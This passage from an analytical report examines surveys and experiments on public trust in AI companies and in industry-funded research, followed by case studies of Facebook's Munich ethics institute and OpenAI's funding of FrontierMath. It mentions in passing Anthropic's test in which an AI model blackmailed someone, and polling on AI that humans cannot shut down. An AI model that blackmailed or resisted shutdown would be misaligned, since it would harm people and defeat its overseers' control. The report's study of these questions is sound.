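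Whether people favor companies or government also depends on the question. In 2018, 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to manage AI in the public's interest, and 26% had that much in the federal government. Anthropic found government slightly ahead. In Verasight's survey, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, and 15% preferred the companies. Verasight's question is about authority, and someone may want an elected government to decide without expecting it to decide well.

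Questions about "companies" in general can hide large differences between them. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents trusted each of the big technology firms less than "tech companies" as a group. They trusted Facebook least, and more than four in ten said they had no confidence in it. The survey took place soon after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, but Facebook had also done badly in the researchers' pilot survey a year earlier.

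### Motives, and what trust in a company leaves out

Verasight's question about motives comes closest to measuring the suspicion that companies use safety for their own ends. The pollster told respondents that AI companies had proposed regulations for their industry and asked which view of those proposals matched their own. Of the respondents, 43% said the proposals were primarily for the companies' benefit, 9% said they were primarily for the public's protection, 15% thought both motives were equally strong, and 33% weren't sure.

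But 43% chose a more specific answer, that the companies would benefit by shaping rules that "favor established players and block competition". This is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to serve the companies they should restrain. The pollster, Verasight, leaves out the detail about competition when it states the finding in its summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Some respondents may have had that detail in mind, while others may have meant only that companies look after themselves. The survey also offered no better option to people who thought the companies wanted good publicity.

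None of the questions in the table is about research. A person may think that Anthropic should not decide the future of AI and still believe its blackmail results, especially because they embarrassed the company. Another may trust a company to build good products but not to evaluate its own work. To measure trust in research, a pollster would have to name a study and its funder, or at least ask about industry funding, as Pew did in 2019 for scientific research in general.

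The Verasight survey included one randomised test of the effect of naming a politician. Half the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support for the proposal was 64% with the name and 69% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Verasight also asked whether various industries do more good or more harm, which is useful when applying evidence from other fields to AI.

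| Industry | More good than harm | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 35% | 31% |
| AI | 27% | 37% |
| Oil and gas | 25% | 40% |
| Social media | 16% | 51% |
| Tobacco | 7% | 75% |

AI companies have a somewhat worse reputation than drug companies and a far better one than tobacco companies. If a sponsor's name affects belief in research through the sponsor's reputation, studies of tobacco funding may overstate the effect of an AI company's name.

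### Independent testing

Most Americans think independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release. In a Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself. People could choose more than one tester, so the 37% may include many who also want someone else to check the company's results.

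Support was even higher in Verasight's survey, where 89% backed a requirement that independent evaluators review the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to disclose the results of their safety tests. But respondents could only support or oppose these ideas. Verasight also asked whether they trusted the U.S. government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe, and this time they could say they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. More than half (56%) gave that answer, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Some of the 89% presumably have no firm view either.

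The word "independent" probably raises these figures as well, because it implies that the tester has no conflict of interest. In a real case, respondents would have to judge that for themselves. A respondent who wants independent experts to do the testing might or might not accept an arrangement like METR's, in which Anthropic could redact parts of the report. Anthropic's finding that 43% of Americans trust "independent experts" has the same problem, because respondents may have pictured anyone from a university professor to a government inspector.

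### What people hold against AI scientists

Surveys about scientists are more relevant to trust in research. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The researchers asked a panel drawn at random from the national population about five qualities: credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society.

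The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that AI scientists got the worst ratings overall, mainly because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences, which lowered their rating for prudence. Opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, as AI became more familiar.

Bias was a separate item on the list, and it wasn't the main reason AI scientists did worse than other scientists. This counts against the idea that the public distrusts AI researchers chiefly because companies pay them. People may still believe that money influences AI scientists, but they may believe much the same of other scientists. The finding is also awkward for safety researchers, who try to prevent unintended harm, because "AI scientists" covers both them and the people who build the systems, and respondents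 could not rate the two groups separately.

Americans' trust in scientific verification has fallen. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 49% of American adults said they were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it, down from 63% in 2020. The figure for verification by an academic institution was 39%. The questions did not mention AI, but the answers show that a university's name on a safety study would not be enough to convince most readers.

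Walter and colleagues also found that politics explained less of people's views on AI scientists than of their views on climate scientists. Walter said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". That may be changing. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% by August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at 46%. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation, however, and these figures measure confidence in the technology rather than opinions of the scientists.

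### Extinction as the weakest message

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore came up about three times per person on average. A message scored well if people often picked it as most compelling and rarely as least compelling. Jobs came first, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

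This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call everything important. But it can't show how strong any message is in absolute terms, because someone alarmed by all four messages on the screen must still pick one as the least compelling. When Verasight asked about each concern separately, 46% were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, almost the same as the 47% who were very concerned about job losses. The two results are compatible, since people can worry equally about two dangers and still be more willing to sign a petition about the one that threatens their own income.

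Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can also drag down the theme's average. The mental health average would have been around zero without a poorly performing message about a user whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore". Existential risk might do better with different wording, although it ranked low across nearly all age groups.

Trippenbach and colleagues think the result arises because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced, but their test measured none of these causes. Zhang and Dafoe's older survey suggests a simpler explanation. Respondents rated preventing accidents that could kill at least a tenth of humanity as less important than stopping AI systems from acting against their users' values, even though the second harm is smaller. Zhang and Dafoe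 concluded that people were considering how likely each problem was. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may be able to face the subject and still prefer to campaign about jobs.

The test also didn't measure whether people believed the messages or trusted the people behind them, so it is evidence about how to win support for regulation, not about whether the public accepts research findings on catastrophic risks.

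### Who paid for the surveys

Several of these surveys come from organisations with an interest in the results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, who work for the Seismic Foundation, argue openly in their paper for mobilising the public. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is concerned with America's position in the AI race. Verasight paid for its own poll, which also advertises its services. Zhang and Dafoe received money from a fund for AI ethics and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors.

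A sponsor's interest in the result doesn't make a survey wrong, and the differences between sponsors don't seem to have much effect on the findings about regulation. The Future of Life Institute's survey found nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Gallup's partner wants the United States to stay ahead, yet 80% of Gallup's respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Annenberg and Rutgers surveys, from universities with no obvious stake in the answer, also found majorities for more or stricter regulation.

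Anthropic's survey is harder to interpret because the company is one of the institutions the public was judging. The 15% figure is unflattering to AI companies, and a firm that only wanted good publicity could have left it out. But Anthropic also used the survey to promote its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety testing. A finding that people distrust AI companies and prefer independent experts supports that proposal and could make Anthropic look better than its rivals. The survey can't show whether Anthropic would deserve that advantage, because the published trust figure covers AI companies as a group.

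## What surveys and experiments show about industry-funded research

Researchers have measured belief in sponsored research mainly in medicine, food science and economics. For AI, pollsters have asked only general questions about funding.

### Approving of the money and doubting the results

In 2019, 58% of American adults said they trusted scientific findings less if an industry group had funded the research, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans are wary of industry-funded research*. Another 32% said it made no difference, and 10% said they trusted the findings more. Only 28% said they trusted findings less if the government had funded the research, while 48% said it made no difference and 23% said they trusted them more.

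Pew Research Center found that 57% of respondents would trust findings more if the researchers made their data public, and 52% would if an independent committee had reviewed the work. Among people who knew a lot about science, 80% said industry funding lowered their trust, compared with 30% of those who knew little.

A slim majority of Americans support industry funding of AI research. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, conducted between 7 and 16 October 2025. In the survey, 52.1% agreed that they supported "industry funding for research that involves artificial intelligence", 24.2% disagreed and the rest did neither. Federal funding had less support, at 46.5%.

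Both results can be true because Pew asked how much people would believe a finding, while the Wisconsin team asked whether people supported the funding. Someone may want companies rather than taxpayers to pay for research and still be suspicious of the results. If the same people had answered both surveys this way, at least 10% would hold both views, since 58% and 52% add up to 110%.

The real overlap is probably larger. In the Wisconsin survey, 60.7% of people with a four-year degree supported industry funding, compared with 39.3% of those with no education beyond high school. Education and knowledge of science tend to go together, so the people most likely to support industry funding may also be the most sceptical of the research it produces. But the Wisconsin question covered all research that involves AI, including medical research, and didn't mention safety.

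### A food company among respected partners

Pew's figures show how people predicted they would react. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) instead ran an experiment, reported in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*. They told 526 Americans about a proposed study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful, and varied only the partners who would carry it out. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, the U.S. public health agency) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit. Each participant read about one of the 15 possible combinations of these partners, chosen at random.

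Participants then rated seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including one about whether the partners would "hide important findings if they don't support their organizations". The average rating measures perceived fairness, with higher numbers meaning fairer.

| Other partners | Without Kellogg's | With Kellogg's |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.64 |
| Purdue | 5.17 | 4.23 |
| CDC | 4.91 | 4.17 |
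| Union of Concerned Scientists | 5.42 | 4.18 |
| Purdue and CDC | 4.86 | 4.23 |
| Purdue and Union of Concerned Scientists | 5.48 | 4.82 |
| CDC and Union of Concerned Scientists | 5.44 | 4.26 |
| All three | 5.29 | 4.56 |

Adding three respected partners raised Kellogg's score from 3.64 to 4.56, still below the 5.17 for Purdue alone. The rise is statistically significant, but the remaining gap is not, because only 26 people read about the full partnership and 36 about Purdue. The overall pattern is more reliable than any one pair of scores. In every row that allows a comparison, the partnership scored lower with Kellogg's than without it. Across all combinations, adding the company lowered the score by 0.92 points.

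The researchers repeated the experiment with 627 people and a more hopeful subject, genetically modified grains designed to absorb fewer toxic substances from the soil. The Food and Drug Administration replaced the CDC. Adding Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.73 points. Only the Union of Concerned Scientists reliably raised the score in both experiments, by 0.41 and 0.27 points. Neither Purdue nor the government agencies had a significant effect.

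People who thought a partnership was unfair were also less willing to change their diet because of its results or to say that the government should pay attention to those results. In a third study, 222 people explained their views in their own words. When Kellogg's was a partner, 69% described it as a problem, and one wrote that its presence "makes me think of the tobacco industry". Only 30% thought the other partners could keep it in check.

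The participants were online workers who earned less than a dollar each, so they don't represent the American public. Besley and colleagues also excluded anyone who couldn't identify the partners afterwards. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a company's name on people who noticed it, which will be larger than the effect on everyone who sees a news story. But the researchers chose Kellogg's because students liked it better than similar companies, and a less popular company might have had a larger negative effect.

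The UK's Alignment Project combines money from AI companies with public and philanthropic money, much like the arrangement in the bottom row of the table. If people react to it the same way, its public partners will reduce suspicion of the companies but not eliminate it.

### Which ties people mind most

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, compared many kinds of conflict of interest. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had a sample of 1,280 American adults, 469 leading academic economists and 777 other economists. Participants read nine short descriptions of findings in random order and rated how much they believed each one. They then read randomly assigned disclosures about the researchers, such as who had paid them, and chose one of seven answers about how each disclosure changed their trust.

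The researchers converted the answers into percentages, counting "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20% fall, "seriously undermines my trust" as 50% and complete distrust as 100%. By this measure, learning of a conflict reduced trust by 28% on average. That figure depends heavily on the percentages chosen. The researchers also used the language model GPT-4o to assign percentages to the same phrases, and its values of 50% for "somewhat" and 75% for "seriously" would have produced a much larger fall.

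The 28% also relies on participants' own reports of how their trust changed, and they knew that the study was about conflicts of interest. The comparisons between versions are stronger evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to versions and didn't have to say which one mattered more. The table gives the average change in trust for some of the disclosures.

| What participants learned | Public | Leading economists | Other economists |
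|---|---|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper and control its findings | −46% | −55% | −58% |
| The company responsible for an industrial accident had hired the firm that declared a house safe | −52% | −49% | −51% |
| An interested company had paid the author a consulting fee | −45% | −29% | −39% |
| An interested company had given the author a research grant | −38% | −28% | −33% |
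| A company had supplied the data, and the result favoured it | −32% | −20% | −23% |
| The author had once written a book that took the same side | −19% | −5% | −6% |
| The company that supplied the data had waived its right to review the paper | +3% | +19% | +23% |

The row about the industrial accident is the closest to AI safety testing, because it describes a company paying an outside firm to check whether the company has caused a danger. Before participants learned who had hired the firm, they trusted its test more than any other finding. Once they knew, their trust fell by about half. Economists reacted almost exactly as the public did.

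Economists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. For a paper on trading strategies whose author had received a $1 million consulting fee, trust fell by 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between companies, but by only 15% among financial economists. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, trust fell by 23% among the industrial organisation specialists and 39% among the financial economists. These groups were very small, with only about 70 specialists in industrial organisation spread over six versions of the trading question. If the pattern is real, AI researchers may be the people least worried about money from AI companies.

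### Why a 28% fall in trust implies a 39% discount

Barrios and colleagues also estimated that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without a conflict, a gap they call the discount. The discount is larger than the fall in trust because readers already suspect that some papers have conflicts, so they believe every paper a little less.

Let a paper without a conflict be worth 1 and a conflicted paper 1 − d, where d is the discount. If readers expect a share λ of papers to have conflicts, they will value a paper of unknown status at the average, 1 − λd. When they learn that it has a conflict, its value drops from 1 − λd to 1 − d. The fall in trust, r, is that drop as a share of the starting value, and solving for the discount gives

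d = r ÷ (1 − λ(1 − r))

To estimate λ, the share of papers with a possible conflict, the researchers read the disclosures for 551 papers that the *American Economic Review* published between 2019 and 2023. They found a possible conflict in 39% of them. With r = 0.28, the formula gives a discount of 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.39 × 0.72) = 0.39, or 39%. The discount equals λ only by coincidence.

The calculation can be checked in the other direction. If 39% of papers have a conflict of interest and each is worth 0.61 of one without, the average paper is worth 0.39 × 0.61 + 0.61 × 1 = 0.85. A reader who learns of a conflict lowers the paper's value from 0.85 to 0.61, a fall of 28%.

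The weak point is λ. It should be the share of conflicted papers that readers expect, but nobody asked readers what they expected. Members of the public have probably never thought about how many articles in an economics journal have conflicts. For a reader who expected none, the discount would be 28%, the same as the fall in trust. Chicago Booth's *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports that the team, using a broad definition, found conflicts in 65% of the journal's papers over one year. That share would raise the discount to 53%. The 39% is therefore a reasonable guess in the middle of a wide range.

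The formula also shows that conflicts of interest hurt researchers who have none. Their papers are worth 1, but readers who can't tell them apart from the rest value them at 0.85. A researcher could recover the difference by declaring that no company paid for or controlled the work, but only if readers believed it. Economists seem to doubt one another's disclosures. Although 78% said their own past disclosures had been adequate, only 2% gave an unqualified yes when asked whether economists in general disclose adequately.

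### Control matters more than the size of the payment

The size of the payment made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust in the paper on trading strategies by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think readers are worried about motivated reasoning, in which people who want a particular answer find it without meaning to cheat. They argue that if readers thought researchers were selling their conclusions, the larger fee should have reduced trust much more.

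A simpler explanation for why the size of the amount had little effect is that each participant saw only one amount. Someone who sees $10,000 with nothing to compare it to may register only that the author took money. Another of the nine descriptions supports this, because stating an amount there had a considerable effect. Trust fell by 20% when participants learned that the supermarket paper's author had been an expert witness for a private company, and by 36% when they also learned that the fee was $400,000.

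Control over publication had the largest effect in the study. All participants read that a credit card company had supplied the data for a paper that found its business practices efficient. Those who then learned that the company had a right of review trusted the paper 52% less, while those who learned that it had waived this right trusted the paper 12% more. Nearly all of the increase came from economists. The public's trust rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance, perhaps because few people outside research know that such rights exist or that giving one up is a concession.

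In this experiment, however, the right of review included the power to decide which findings to make public. Many real agreements grant less power than that. For example, Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's 2026 report, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so. A right to protect trade secrets might reduce trust much less than a right to suppress results, but Barrios and colleagues did not test the two separately.

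Their paper gives an example of why readers might worry. In leaked messages, Uber executives discussed whether to give data to an academic who wanted to do an independent, unpaid study. Some feared they would "lose editorial control". A senior colleague said the risk was low because the company could help frame the study, and "we also decide what data we share with him". A truthful disclosure that Uber had paid nothing would have left out this influence over the framing and the data.

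Barrios and colleagues recommend that journals publish agreements between researchers and data owners, and reject papers when the owner has the right to review them for any purpose other than confidentiality. For AI safety research, the equivalent would be publishing the terms on which a company gives outsiders access to its models.

### Doctors who took no notice of the funder

Experiments on doctors have produced conflicting results. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 American internal medicine specialists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and funding disclosure. The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones, but whatever a trial's quality, they rated it as less rigorous and were less willing to act on it if a drug company had paid for it. Barrios and colleagues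 report that the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after one funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the U.S. government's medical research agency. According to NEJM Clinician, NIH funding inspired more confidence than any other disclosure.

In a Dutch experiment, psychiatrists rated a drug trial about equally credible whether or not they were told of its industry ties. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent 395 psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. Half of the versions said that a drug company had funded the trial and that the second author was a consultant for that company. The psychiatrists rated credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with this information and 4.76 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The margin of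 error allows for a true drop of at most about half a point, or a tenth of the rating, so the experiment is good evidence against a large effect.

The researchers afterwards asked the same psychiatrists whether a drug company can influence study results, and average agreement was 8.0 out of 10. Yet even those who agreed most strongly had not rated the sponsored trial lower. Researchers who had asked only this question would have concluded that sponsorship seriously damages credibility.

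The table compares these trials with two others. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used summaries of 75 real industry-funded trials and hid or revealed the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011) described an invented study of an antidepressant for children.

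| Experiment | Readers | Did they know the aim? | What some readers learned | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 American doctors | Yes | That a drug company had paid | Lower |
| Lacasse and Leo | 50 American hospital staff | No | That the author earned about $100,000 a year from the drug's maker and had not written the paper | 11 points lower on a 35-point scale |
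| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French family doctors | No | The funder, or the funder and the authors' ties | No large effect |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | No | The funder and one author's consultancy | No significant effect |

Knowing the study's aim may explain why Kesselheim's doctors responded differently from the Dutch and French doctors. According to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s blog, Kesselheim's doctors knew the researchers were investigating funding disclosure. The Dutch and French doctors were given no hint of this. A doctor who knows the aim will look for the disclosure and may feel obliged to react to it.

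But Lacasse and Leo also hid their aim, and they found the largest effect of all. Their description was far more damning, because it combined a large income with a secret ghostwriter, and it came before the results instead of after them. Their study was also small, and both authors disclosed that they belonged to a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion. How damning a description is and how prominently it appears therefore probably matter at least as much as whether readers know the experiment's aim.

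The French trial is less conclusive than the Dutch one. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues designed it to detect only a large effect, and its margin of error allows for a drop of 1.3 points out of 10 when readers saw both the funder and the authors' ties. Doctors who were not told the funder may also have assumed that the manufacturer had paid for the research.

People who read about an AI safety study in the news are in much the same position as the Dutch psychiatrists, because nothing draws their attention to the funder. A disclosure probably has little effect on most of these readers, regardless of what they would say in a poll. A headline that leads with the company's funding may have a much larger effect.

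### Is it reasonable to discount sponsored work?

Kesselheim and colleagues were troubled by their result, because doctors had discounted even large and well-designed trials. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that "methodologic rigor", not the funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility. A patient may suffer if a doctor ignores a good drug because of who paid to test it. But readers can't see everything that affects rigour, because a summary describes the trial a company ran, not the comparisons it decided against or the results it didn't publish.

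How much to discount a sponsored study should depend on how much sponsorship changes results. Barrios and colleagues pooled the findings of 53 articles on this question in medicine. The odds of a result favouring the drug's maker were 1.39 times as high when there was industry funding or a financial tie. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of independent studies favour a drug, the odds are 1, and about 58% of sponsored studies would favour it (1.39 ÷ 2.39).

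The odds ratio was much higher for observational studies (22.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 96%) than for randomised trials (1.26, which would raise it to 56%). Barrios and colleagues suggest that trials leave less room for bias because researchers must register their methods in advance.

However, 1.26 probably understates the usual gap in trials. The pooling method gives the most weight to the estimates with the smallest margins of error. By far the smallest was reported by Gartlehner and colleagues, whose analysis of antidepressant trials found an odds ratio of 1.07. Two much larger collections of trials, by Oostrom and by Adda and colleagues, had odds ratios of 2.7 and 5.1. The gap isn't all bias, since companies may choose to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

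Barrios and colleagues adapt a formula from earlier work to show how such bias should affect belief. Suppose that half of the ideas researchers test are true, and that a study detects an effect 80% of the time when there is one and reports one 5% of the time when there isn't. Out of 1,000 studies, 400 will correctly report an effect and 25 will wrongly report one, so a positive result is right 94% of the time (400 ÷ 425).

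Now suppose that sponsorship turns 16% of the failures into successes, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 58%. The true ideas had 100 failures and the false ones had 475, so the sponsored studies gain 16 correct findings and 76 wrong ones. A positive result is now right 80% of the time (416 ÷ 517), down from 94%, which would justify a discount of about 15%. With the much larger bias in observational studies, the same calculation gives about 45%.

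On these assumptions, a 39% discount is too large for the average sponsored study in medicine but about right for the kinds most open to bias. The right discount depends on a study's method, which supports Kesselheim's view in one respect. A sponsored study with a plan fixed in advance deserves more trust than one whose researchers could choose what to measure after seeing the data.

Barrios and colleagues ran a similar check on economics research. In one review, all the papers by central bank employees found that quantitative easing, a policy of buying bonds to stimulate the economy, significantly raised output, compared with only half of the papers by other economists. The team calculated that a rational reader should trust the central bankers' findings 16% less. In its survey, trust in an expert witness fell by a similar amount, 14.5%, if the witness had worked for the government.

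This agreement depends on a mistake in the calculation. The team assumed that bias turns half of the failures into successes, because the success rates differ by 50 percentage points. But raising the success rate from 50% to 100% requires turning all of the failures into successes. With that correction, the formula justifies a fall of 26%, and the survey participants seem too trusting.

Scholars' behavior also differs from their survey answers. In the *American Economic Review*, empirical papers with conflicts of interest averaged 209 citations and those without averaged 186, a difference that could be due to chance. In medicine, Leuz and colleagues found that disclosing industry ties made the editors of a guide for family doctors between 7% and 16.5% less likely to recommend an article. Barrios and colleagues think this understates the loss of trust, because the editors may not want to offend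 powerful authors. The gap between survey answers and behavior could equally mean that people report larger reactions in a survey than they have at work.

How much less we trust a company-funded study should also depend on which result the company wanted. Participants in the survey seemed to understand this. When a ride-sharing company had supplied the data for a study of its services, trust fell by 27% if the result favoured the company and by 13% if it didn't. Tijdink and colleagues found that psychiatrists thought the invented trial more credible when the new drug did no better than an existing one (5.10 against 4.29). This was true whether or not they knew that a company had paid for the trial.

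### Applying the results to AI safety research

No published experiment seems to have varied the sponsor of an AI study, on safety or any other topic, and measured how much readers believed it. Any estimate of how much company money reduces trust in AI safety research is therefore an inference from other fields. In an article for ANU Reporter (2024), Kimin Eom, a researcher at the Australian National University, described an American study in which information about scientists' financial motives lowered trust in science. Eom also warned that people could start to associate AI research with industry interests.

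Citation counts can't show whether people trust company-funded research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that other researchers cite company-funded papers more, but this may be because the companies have more computing power or hire better-known people. Researchers can also cite a paper to criticize it.

Readers of AI research may already expect company involvement. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) cites Abdalla and Abdalla's finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. If readers know this and discount conflicted papers by 39%, as in economics, they would value the average paper at 1 − 0.59 × 0.39 = 0.77 of an unconflicted one. Learning of a conflict would then reduce their trust by only 21%, instead of 28%. A small reaction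 to a company's name could therefore mean that readers had already discounted the whole field, including independent researchers' work.

Company involvement also has benefits that an experiment with a breakfast cereal maker would not measure. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites evidence that academics with industry funding publish more and can study more novel questions. It also cites critics who think technology firms support AI ethics research to improve their image. In AI safety, people might trust a company's researchers more because they have access to its unreleased models.

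Readers can't easily tell which result an AI company wants, and this is the greatest difference from medicine. A drug company wants its drug to work, so readers know to be suspicious of good news. An AI company gains if people think its models are safe, but it may also gain from alarming results, as critics of Anthropic's blackmail test argued. An experiment on trust in AI safety research would have to vary both the result and the sponsor, and ask readers which result they thought the sponsor wanted.

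## Two disputed sponsors: Facebook's ethics institute in Munich and OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The experiments on sponsorship mostly asked people to react to a paragraph about a made-up study. Two real disputes show what happened when an AI company paid outsiders for AI research. In January 2019, Facebook announced that it would fund an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and critics objected within days. OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which it was about to report a record score, became public in December 2024.

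The Munich institute works on the ethics of AI, and FrontierMath measures how capable a model is rather than how dangerous, so neither project is AI safety research in the narrow sense. But Facebook named safety among the institute's subjects in its announcement, and some people thought FrontierMath would provide a warning when AI was becoming dangerous. These are also the disputes closest to AI safety research that have a good public record, which includes the sponsors' promises, some of the contract terms and the objections.

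### The gift to Munich

Facebook promised the institute $7.5 million over five years, which TUM (2019) gave as €6.5 million. Quiñonero Candela (2019), Facebook's director of applied machine learning, announced the institute in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. The New Statesman, a British magazine, counted the word "independent" five times in the post. *Facebook funds AI ethics center in Munich* (2019), a report by the German broadcaster DW, repeated the word in its opening sentence.

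The post also said that Facebook would help offer "an industry perspective on academic research proposals", to make them "more actionable and impactful". A promise to let researchers reach their own conclusions doesn't cover this kind of influence. A sponsor that comments on proposals can affect which questions researchers ask, even if it never sees a result before publication.

Christoph Lütge, the professor of business ethics who was to lead the institute, said a written agreement left it "entirely free" to spend the money on any research. According to Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), Lütge also promised that no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. The money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers instead of permanent professors, so the institute would be under less pressure to please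 Facebook to get a second grant. That protects the university better than the researchers, who would still need jobs when their contracts ended.

The critics worried less about Facebook dictating the institute's findings than about the company benefiting from the institute regardless of what it found. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Delft University of Technology, warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies try to stave off regulation by claiming to act ethically. She said she didn't know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, welcomed company money for ethics research but said it should not count as "absolution".

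Chris Köver was harsher in *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the German digital-rights site Netzpolitik.org, calling the gift a successful marketing measure. Facebook was trying to recover from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Large German news outlets had reported its commitment to ethics straight after the announcement, so on this view the gift had helped Facebook's image before the institute hired anyone.

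Lütge called the arrangement a "win-win" and told Times Higher Education that a better reputation for Facebook was acceptable if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. He also said Facebook could not simply hand over the money and ignore the findings. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but he conceded the critics' main point, that Facebook could benefit from the institute's name regardless of the institute's work.

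### Assurances about an unseen contract

Members of two parliaments asked about the agreement. In February 2019, the German federal government answered questions from the Left party (Deutscher Bundestag, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, 2019). It said that outside funding, including from business, did not call the independence of research into question, and that protecting academic freedom was the university's job. It also said it had no details of the agreement.

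In July, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government for the contract's wording. The government replied, in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), that any influence by Facebook was "ausgeschlossen" (ruled out). But the ministry did not have the contract's text and was relying on TUM's statement that Facebook had set no conditions, and on the university's codes of conduct for research and fundraising.

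Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences, later wrote about the contract in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, under a headline that called it secret. The contract required the Munich university to get Facebook's written approval before appointing a different director. Kreiss accused the university of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing arm.

The clause about the director was a condition on the institute's most important appointment, so the public assurances of "no conditions" were too strong. It let Facebook block a replacement but not remove a sitting director, so a university that wanted a more critical director would have had to ask the company first. Anyone who had accepted the assurances had reason to feel misled, even though Facebook had announced its gift on the first day. The clause doesn't show that Facebook influenced any finding, however, and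 sponsors often back a project because they trust the person in charge.

The institute opened in October 2019. AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) describes its first projects as ranging from self-driving cars to regulation, and repeats that the donation came without conditions. The institute is now part of the university's School of Social Sciences and Technology, founded in 2021, and Lütge is still its director. Its survival and its work on subjects far from Facebook's business don't settle whether the money affected its research, because a social media company might welcome ethics research on other industries. A fair test would count how often the institute published criticism of social media companies and compare that with the count for similar institutes that took no money from those companies.

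### The late disclosure of FrontierMath's sponsor

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to compare AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built it from very difficult mathematics problems and intended to keep the answers private. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

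The sequence of events below comes from Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* and the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, where the complaint began and Epoch's staff first answered it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before November 2024 | Nat Friedman, a technology investor, pays for a pilot. OpenAI then commissions 300 problems, under a contract that requires its permission before Epoch names it in public. Epoch asks for that permission before the launch. |
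| 7 November 2024 | Epoch announces FrontierMath. The first four versions of its paper do not mention OpenAI. |
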